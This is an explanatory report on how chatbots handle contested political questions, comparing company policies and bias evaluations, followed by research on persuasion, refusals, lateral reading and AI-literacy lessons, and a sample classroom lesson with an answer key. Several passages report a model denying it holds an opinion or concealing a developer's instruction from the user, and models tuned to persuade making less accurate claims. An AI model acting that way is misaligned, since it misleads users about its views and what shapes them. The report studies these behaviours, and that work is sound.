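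Anthropic takes a similar starting position in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 text). It compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, and by default wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This restraint applies to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't like it.

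The companies differ most on how a chatbot should respond when a user asks directly for its opinion. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one, whereas OpenAI's 2025 examples include the chatbot denying that it has an opinion. Anthropic has therefore kept the honesty argument from its 2024 essay but moved closer to OpenAI in practice, because a user who asks either company's chatbot about abortion will usually get a description of the different positions without the chatbot's own view.

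In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to form a character. His main criticism is that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. Rules are easier for outsiders to audit, but in hard cases a chatbot must first decide whether a question is contested.

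Users of products that other companies build on OpenAI's models may get neither default. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks what it believes, the model answers with a flat "No" and an argument. OpenAI concedes that this user may not know about the instruction. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the instructions that users don't see.

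### How the companies test for political slant

OpenAI built its test from about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. In the neutral version about the US border, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while in the charged conservative version the user describes the country as "being invaded".

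Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for five faults, which OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines as follows:

- *User invalidation* is dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- *User escalation* is repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- *Personal political expression* is presenting political opinions as the model's own instead of attributing them to others.
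- *Asymmetric coverage* is stressing one side when the user hasn't asked for one.
- *Political refusal* is declining to engage without a valid reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The bias was usually the model stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more than another, or amplifying the user's slant.

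OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed any sign of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were about politics (an invented figure), 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones, which would still be low.

OpenAI's test is of limited use to designers of blended answers for two reasons. It excluded web search, so the scores don't cover which pages ChatGPT finds or how it weighs them. It also counts personal political expression as a fault, so a chatbot that perfectly followed a policy of giving labelled views would lose points for expressing them. The scores measure how well a model follows OpenAI's policy, but they aren't evidence that the policy is right.

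*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tests whether chatbots give the same help to both political sides. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and another for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A model then grades whether the chatbot was equally thorough and willing to help in both answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

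A pair of essays can score as even because both are good or because both are equally half-hearted, so Anthropic also counted refusals and answers that acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Their headline scores are nearly identical, which is a good reason to publish more than one number. Both companies used their own models as graders, and all the models tested are now old. Neither test measured whether readers found the answers fair or changed their minds after reading them.

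### Facts can persuade more than opinions

The largest study of political persuasion by chatbots gives reason to qualify an idea that all three policies partly rest on, that evidence is safer than opinion. According to this idea, users should be free to decide if the chatbot supplies facts and withholds its verdict.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to change people's minds on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. They told some models to use a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, and others to provide as much information as possible.

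Giving people information was the most persuasive approach. Prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%, and further training for persuasion raised it by as much as 51%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by adding more factual claims to the conversation, but they also tended to make those claims less accurate. The accuracy finding draws on 466,769 checked claims, so a few bad answers are unlikely to explain it.

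These results show that a chatbot can change people's views without a sentence beginning "I think", and that giving a long series of facts may be the most effective way to do it. They don't measure how much an ordinary answer setting out two positions changes views, because these models were used to persuade and the participants had agreed to a political conversation for a study.

A designer who deletes the verdict from a one-sided answer therefore also removes a sign of its slant. If the streetlight answer lost only "The council made the right choice" and kept its figures on savings, electricity and crime, it would still lead readers to the same conclusion, but without the sentence that made the slant obvious. He and Liu's sidebar, which moved people towards the policy they were researching, may have worked in a similar way.

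People ought to change their minds when they learn something true and relevant, and a fact with a source gives them something to check, so facts are not necessarily as dangerous as opinions. Facts are dangerous when they are false or when someone has picked them to suit one side. A reader can detect that kind of selection only by knowing what was left out.

Users sometimes select evidence that agrees with them through the questions they ask, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with conversational search based on a language model. People using conversational search asked more questions that favoured what they already believed, and this bias grew when the model gave an opinion that agreed with theirs.

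Citations could make a one-sided answer more misleading. Someone who asks "Why are streetlight switch-offs dangerous?" has requested one side, and a chatbot that answers with six good links makes an existing belief look well researched. Li and Aral found that links raise trust whether or not they work, so the reader may feel better informed without having seen any objections. This evidence suggests that it is worthwhile for a chatbot to use a little editorial judgement and follow its answer with a sentence on the strongest evidence against the question's premise.

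### How users take a refusal

A chatbot that withholds its view may seem to be refusing to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people a series of 18 responses, some correct and some wrong. Depending on the group, the chatbot refused never, occasionally or often, and either explained its refusals or didn't. The explanations were that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

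People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent.

People rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused questions as no more accurate than those of one that never refused, so they did not take its refusals as a sign that it was sure of its other answers. Participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty judged the refusing chatbots more harshly overall and were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

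Nahar and colleagues excluded questions about politics and religion, so their results concern only matters of fact. Users may well accept "I don't take sides on abortion" more readily than "I am unable to answer that question" when the question has a known answer. Still, the results suggest a problem for companies that train on users' ratings, since this training would reward a confident guess over an honest refusal. They also suggest that a chatbot withholding a view will annoy users least if it declines only the verdict, briefly gives the reason, and answers everything else.

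### One question under three policies

Take the invented town again. A resident asks, "Should the council keep turning the streetlights off at night?" A chatbot that withholds its view might write:

"The scheme saved £140,000 in a year, according to the council's accounts, and the police recorded no rise in night-time crime. Supporters argue that the money does more good elsewhere. Opponents argue that people who finish work after midnight shouldn't have to walk home in the dark, and that crime figures leave out those who have stopped going out. The decision depends on whether a saving shared by everyone justifies the burden on a few people."

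This is clear and mostly fair, but "a few" is slanted because nobody has counted the people who walk home after midnight or stay in because of the dark. The pages from the original answer also contain nothing by opponents, so the chatbot must either search for their arguments or write them from its training. If it writes them from its training, it should add that it found no local source for them.

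Under a policy of labelled views, the chatbot would give the same evidence and add the opinion the user asked for: "I think the footpaths from the station should be lit until the last train, because I care more about people getting home safely than about that part of the saving. I don't know what it would cost, and someone who puts the budget first could reasonably disagree."

The resident gains an option that the debate had left out, and can see which value it is based on. But the chatbot may suggest the same footpaths to every neighbour who asks, and the council could receive two hundred letters proposing them and assume that the residents had reached the idea independently. The compromise also sounds more neutral than it is, because it still favours one side on how much the council should spend.

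A chatbot that only returns sources would list the council's accounts, the police figures, the interview with the councillor who proposed the scheme, and the online survey that 212 people filled in. It could label each source in those words and add, "I found nothing by residents who oppose the scheme." That sentence might be the most useful in any of the three answers. How useful the rest of the answer is depends on whether the resident reads the sources.

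The best default for a general chatbot here is probably to set out the positions, with the source labels and the note about missing opponents, and to give a view only if a resident asks for one. The council's chatbot should be stricter because it belongs to one of the parties. It should disclose that, link to the opponents, and give no verdict even when a resident presses for one.

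## Teaching people to read a blended answer

Source labels and a note about missing opponents would make the streetlight answer easier to check, but the resident would still have to do the checking. Few people have time to check every sentence, so a lesson should teach them where to look first. Afterwards, a learner should be able to do four things with an answer like this:

- Say which parts came from a source, and which source.
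- Spot a verdict that the answer credits to nobody, such as "The council made the right choice".
- Open the citation that matters most to the decision. For someone worried about crime, it is the link to the councillor's interview.
- Find a source that the chatbot didn't supply and that doesn't depend on the ones it did.

School frameworks include some of this in more general terms. The draft framework that the OECD and the European Commission published in May 2025 lists 22 competences, including deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. UNESCO's 2024 framework for students lists 12, covering attitudes, ethics, techniques and system design. Both set goals but leave schools to design the lessons, and none of the trials described below was designed to test either framework. The OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA tests of 15-year-olds, which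 should show what pupils can do but not which lessons helped them.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading, which professional fact-checkers do routinely, means leaving a page or an answer to see what independent sources say about it. Slides from the Digital Inquiry Group (2025), an American organisation that develops lessons on judging online information, use the example of the Employment Policies Institute, whose website carries articles against raising the minimum wage. The site's content looks like research even to someone who studies it closely, but a reader who searches for the institute's name in a new tab can find out about Rick Berman, the public relations executive behind it. The slides also recommend "click restraint", which means looking through the search results before opening one.

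A chatbot's answer is harder to investigate this way because it draws on several sources. Searching for "ChatGPT" won't reveal that the words "safe for most adults" came from a company that sells the tablets. The reader has to pick a claim, find out who made it, and investigate that source. Students may see little reason to do this. In a pilot study described in Education Week (2025), the Digital Inquiry Group asked students to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. The group suspects that the chatbot's confident tone swayed them.

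Mike Caulfield, an information literacy specialist, turned lateral reading into a set of moves called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. For chatbots he has proposed a shorter set, which Simmons University reports as "Get it in, track it down, follow up".

Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise about a news story that chocolate improves memory. Students put the claim into Google's AI Mode and follow a link to a news site, then another to the study. The study's highlights mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but don't mention chocolate. The students then decide whether to test "this study shows that chocolate increases recall" or "eating chocolate improves memory", write out the exact claim, and ask for a table of the evidence, the rebuttals and the strength of each.

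In a later version, Caulfield moves the source check later and has students first ask for the evidence for and against a claim. He reports in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* that he ran more than a thousand tests, in which almost any neutral follow-up question improved AI Mode's answers. Other researchers should repeat these tests, because he built the program that graded the answers and had worked with Google on teaching materials for AI Mode.

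Caulfield's own example shows the risk of leaving sources until later. When asked whether a bowling company was bad for league play, AI Mode answered that one busy Saturday can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over a year. Many of the answer's citations were to Reddit. Caulfield advises tracing a figure like this before sharing it, but a student who stops after the second step may remember it as a fact. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield still recommends the original SIFT to people who begin with an ordinary web search.

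A class sheet, William & Mary's *Lateral Reading with AI* (2026), keeps the sources in view throughout. Students copy an excerpt from a Google AI summary into one column and matching passages from two of its cited pages into the next two. They then look for a new perspective. That last step is easy to drop when time runs short, but it is the only one that takes students beyond the pages Google chose. Teachers who want a ready-made lesson can also use Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* or the 60-minute plan by Mah, in *How do I fact-check AI search results?*

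### Checking in a circle

By opening a chatbot's links, readers can check whether it summarised those pages fairly, but not whether the pages are right or whether better sources contradict them. If the man with the magnesium question opens the seller's page and finds "safe for most adults", he has confirmed the summary but learned nothing new about safety.

In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), of the Technion in Israel, observed people checking answers this way. In the summer of 2023, they watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 look into everyday scientific questions with Google and Bing Chat (now Copilot). Everyone had to advise a friend about an expensive juice "detox" kit, then chose a second topic, such as Ritalin for children. Half started the detox question with Google and half with Bing Chat, and they swapped the order for the second topic.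 The researchers interviewed everyone afterwards.

When using Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official or academic ones even when these weren't at the top of the results. When using Bing Chat, half opened the links it gave to check whether it had summarised them correctly, which Dabran-Zivan and colleagues call "representation evaluation". Twelve participants judged the chatbot by the names of the websites it cited, and twelve trusted it because they thought machines were more objective than people.

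Nobody asked Bing Chat why it had chosen its sources or whether scientists agreed, although participants had seen this kind of question in an earlier session. Seeing the questions once was not enough, so a lesson needs to have students practise asking them.

People's habits on Google weren't ideal either. In the interviews, 26 people called an author's expertise important, but only one had searched for information about an author. Sixteen used both Google and Bing Chat to look for support for what they already believed. One of them, who opposed disposable cutlery, searched Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages" and then asked Bing Chat for the same thing.

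Most participants were new to chatbots, and people may check more when researchers are watching. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues present the study as evidence that these habits exist and don't claim to show how common they are.

They suggest asking the chatbot questions such as "What is the expertise of the sources you relied on?" The reply may give a reader useful leads, but it isn't an independent check. In Penn State's *Q&A*, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar recommends cross-checking with a tool that doesn't use a language model, such as classic Google search.

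That is better advice, but the reader may still end up at the same source if the chatbot searched the same index. Someone who checks Copilot by typing the same question into Bing may find the same dietitian and mistake her for a second opinion. Two links can also share one source. The local newspaper, for example, may have copied the streetlight savings from the council's accounts.

Students can avoid this circularity by changing the search. They can look up the publisher's name or search for the opposite conclusion ("magnesium sleep no benefit"). For each new page, they should ask where its author got the information.

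### A search assistant that wouldn't give the answer

Software could prompt people to do this while they search. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built an assistant that coached people in lateral reading and other ways of judging sources but wouldn't answer their question. They tested it with 261 adults, who each used a search page to answer one yes-or-no question about a treatment. The correct answers, taken from the medical evidence reviewer Cochrane, were that melatonin helps with jet lag, but antioxidants don't help female fertility problems and traction doesn't help lower back pain.

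One group had ordinary search results. A second group also had an overview from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. The third group had both, plus the assistant.

| What people had | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Results and wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Results, wrong overview and assistant | 52.2% | 42.4% |

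The wrong overview clearly did harm. Bink and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have reduced that harm, because the third group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with ordinary results. But the third group's accuracy was still almost 14 percentage points lower, and its 9-point advantage over the group with only the overview could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

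Talking to the assistant also took time that people might have spent reading. Conversations averaged about three minutes in a study designed to take seven, and most people then opened no results. Across the three groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, although more careful people may also be more likely to open results. Some participants liked the coaching, but others, including one who wrote "if i knew that i wouldnt need you", wanted an answer.

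People who left the overview for the search results didn't necessarily get a balanced view. Snippets that said only that a treatment worked were about twice as common as snippets that said only that it didn't. Of people's first clicks on these two kinds of snippet, 97% went to those that said the treatment worked. People answered correctly 89% of the time about melatonin, where the answer was yes, but only 42% and 33% of the time about the two treatments that don't work. A good lesson should therefore have students look for evidence against a claim before they accept it.

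The experiment measured answers people gave with the assistant on the screen. It can't show whether they would check more carefully the next day without the assistant, which a teacher would want to know.

### What lessons and warnings change

A lesson can make people better at detecting errors, or it can make them reject more answers, whether right or wrong. A test that contains only wrong answers can't distinguish these effects. Four trials give some idea of which is more likely.

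Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised improving questions and judging replies. Two days later the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers compared 76 of them with 40 pupils from classes that had no workshop.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a full text about how ChatGPT works and its limits, or only the text's general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

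Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, asked 897 Canadians to judge four real and four invented news items, after showing some of them a two-minute video about using AI to make political disinformation. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, showed Australians without a university degree an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Their analysis covered 592 people, including a group that saw neither.

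| Lesson | Detecting errors | General distrust | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | Judged the chatbot's replies more accurately | Little sign of it: accepted well-written suggested questions about as often (74% against 79%) | Two days later |
| Text (Puppart and Aru) | Accepted 49% of wrong suggestions, against 56% (not significant) | Rejected 37% of correct suggestions, against 19% | Same session |
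| Video (Tulin and colleagues) | No better at telling real news from false | Called more news false, including real news | Same session |
| Animation or images (Ayre and colleagues) | Not tested | Trust of 2.58 or 2.84 out of 5, against 3.17 | Once, after viewing |

The Estonian result shows how a lesson can backfire. Half of the suggestions were right, so students who read the full text chose correctly whether to use a suggestion roughly 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Those who read the full text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. The study had only 36 students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

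The French workshop had the best result of the four lessons, and was also the longest and the only one with practice. After a poor reply to a vague question, 59% of trained pupils' attempts included a follow-up question, compared with 28% for the others. The trained pupils' final scores were only slightly higher (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). The researchers assigned whole classes instead of individuals, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed for reasons other than the training. The result supports practising with real answers, but the study didn't test lateral reading, because the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources.

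The Australian materials made people cautious more selectively. People became less willing to ask ChatGPT to interpret a blood test or advise on symptoms, but no less willing to use it to learn about a health condition. The trial measured people's intentions, so it can't show whether they would notice a wrong answer.

Short warnings have mixed results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) found, in an experiment with 208 Korean adults, that a warning about AI "hallucination", or made-up information, reduced acceptance of false statements. The warning may have helped people detect falsehoods or made them more distrustful in general, and only a matching test with true statements would show which. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau of TRR 318, a German research centre, urged people to be sceptical of an AI system's advice on classifying images, and this tended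 to worsen the participants' performance.

Specific corrections may work better than general warnings. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments in which 1,223 people read a misleading AI-written article. Warning them beforehand about AI text lowered their trust in such text generally, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's notice that it "can make mistakes" had no effect either. Explaining what was wrong with the article reduced its influence, and combining the explanation with the advance warning removed it.

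In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong but better when it was right, so lowering trust may not be a sensible aim. The Estonian students' results show the harm when distrust grows faster than the ability to judge.

None of these results shows that the effect of a lesson about chatbots lasts longer than two days. The evidence is better for lessons on related skills. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite research in which students who combined lateral reading with click restraint and careful use of Wikipedia became better at telling good science sources from poor ones. Much larger trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 244 schools and 11,344 students, tested a programme of ten lessons on judging health claims. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* reports that by the end of the term, the share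 of students who passed a critical-thinking test was 33 percentage points higher with the lessons. A single class would probably have a smaller effect.

Asking students how much they have learned is a poor substitute for testing them. In the French study, pupils' own ratings of their knowledge and habits didn't predict how they used the chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with it by more than novices did. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evaluations of teacher training have the same weakness, because they rely largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

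### A 20-minute lesson

This lesson uses an invented school, so the teacher can print every page and know every answer. In the lesson, a pupil has asked a chatbot, "Should our school start an hour later, like Northfield School?" The class gets the first two columns of the table, and the teacher keeps the third.

| What the chatbot wrote | Link | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Northfield moved its start from 8.30 to 9.30 in September 2024. | School website | Fact from a source. Correct. |
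| 2. Its pupils now sleep 40 minutes longer on school nights. | University survey | Misleading. The gain was 40 minutes in the first month but 10 by the sixth. |
| 3. Late arrivals have fallen by a third. | School website; local newspaper | Correct, but the newspaper copied the website, so the two links are one source. |
| 4. Teenagers' body clocks run later than adults'. | None | Correct, but the answer shows no source. "No source" doesn't mean "false". |
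| 5. Parents have adapted easily. | School website | The headteacher's opinion, which the chatbot presents as a fact. |
| 6. A later start is clearly worth it. | None | A verdict that the answer credits to nobody. It is the chatbot's own. |

The teacher prints the three linked pages and a report by school inspectors that the chatbot didn't cite. The inspectors did their own count of late arrivals from the registers and found the same fall. They also spoke to several parents who now pay for childcare before school.

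1. **Minutes 0–3.** The teacher explains that some of the statements are right. Pupils read the answer alone and write down whether their school should start later.
2. **Minutes 3–8.** In pairs, they mark each statement as having a source, having no source or being a verdict. Statement 5 will probably fool most of them, because it has a link and they haven't opened it yet.
3. **Minutes 8–12.** Each pair chooses one link to open and explains the choice before getting the page. The survey is the best choice if sleep is the main reason for the change, but a pair that cares more about parents could defend the school website.
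4. **Minutes 12–16.** Pupils write a search that might find somebody other than the school. "Northfield School later start parents childcare" is better than repeating the original question. Then everyone gets the inspectors' report and finds one statement it confirms and one it casts doubt on.
5. **Minutes 16–20.** They rewrite statement 5 so that it names the headteacher, and look again at their decision from the first step. Keeping it is fine if they can give a reason.

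A pupil who checks statement 2 by looking only for "40 minutes" will find it on the survey page and may stop reading, so the teacher should ask what happened after the first month. The EBU's toolkit of error types is a good source of real examples for a second lesson.

### A test that doesn't reward suspicion

The tests before and after the lesson should each use a new chatbot answer with eight factual statements, four right and four wrong. Some of the right statements should have no link, and some of the wrong ones should link to a real page. Pupils can open any two pages, and then must accept or reject every statement. Otherwise, a pupil could answer "I'd check it" every time and appear to have learned more than they had.

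The table shows a class's average score before the lesson and two possible results afterwards.

| | Before | After: more suspicious | After: better at judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements accepted (of 4) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong statements rejected (of 4) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Correct decisions (of 8)** | **4** | **4** | **6** |

On a test made up only of wrong statements, both classes would show the same improvement, from 1 to 3. The first row shows that the suspicious class also rejected true statements. This can be a problem in schools. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT more often ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong than followed an incorrect one.

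Two further items should test whether pupils can tell who holds an opinion in the answer, with "the chatbot" and "can't tell from this" among the options. The teacher should score these separately, since a pupil may judge facts well and still miss an opinion that isn't attributed to anyone. Bink and colleagues' health questions would suit an additional exercise with live search, because Cochrane's verdicts can serve as the answer key and include one treatment that works and two that don't.

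Half the class should take the two tests in the opposite order, in case one is easier. A second class that takes both tests before the lesson would show how much of any improvement comes from practice with the test. A third test about six weeks later, again with a new answer, would show whether pupils still check without a recent reminder.
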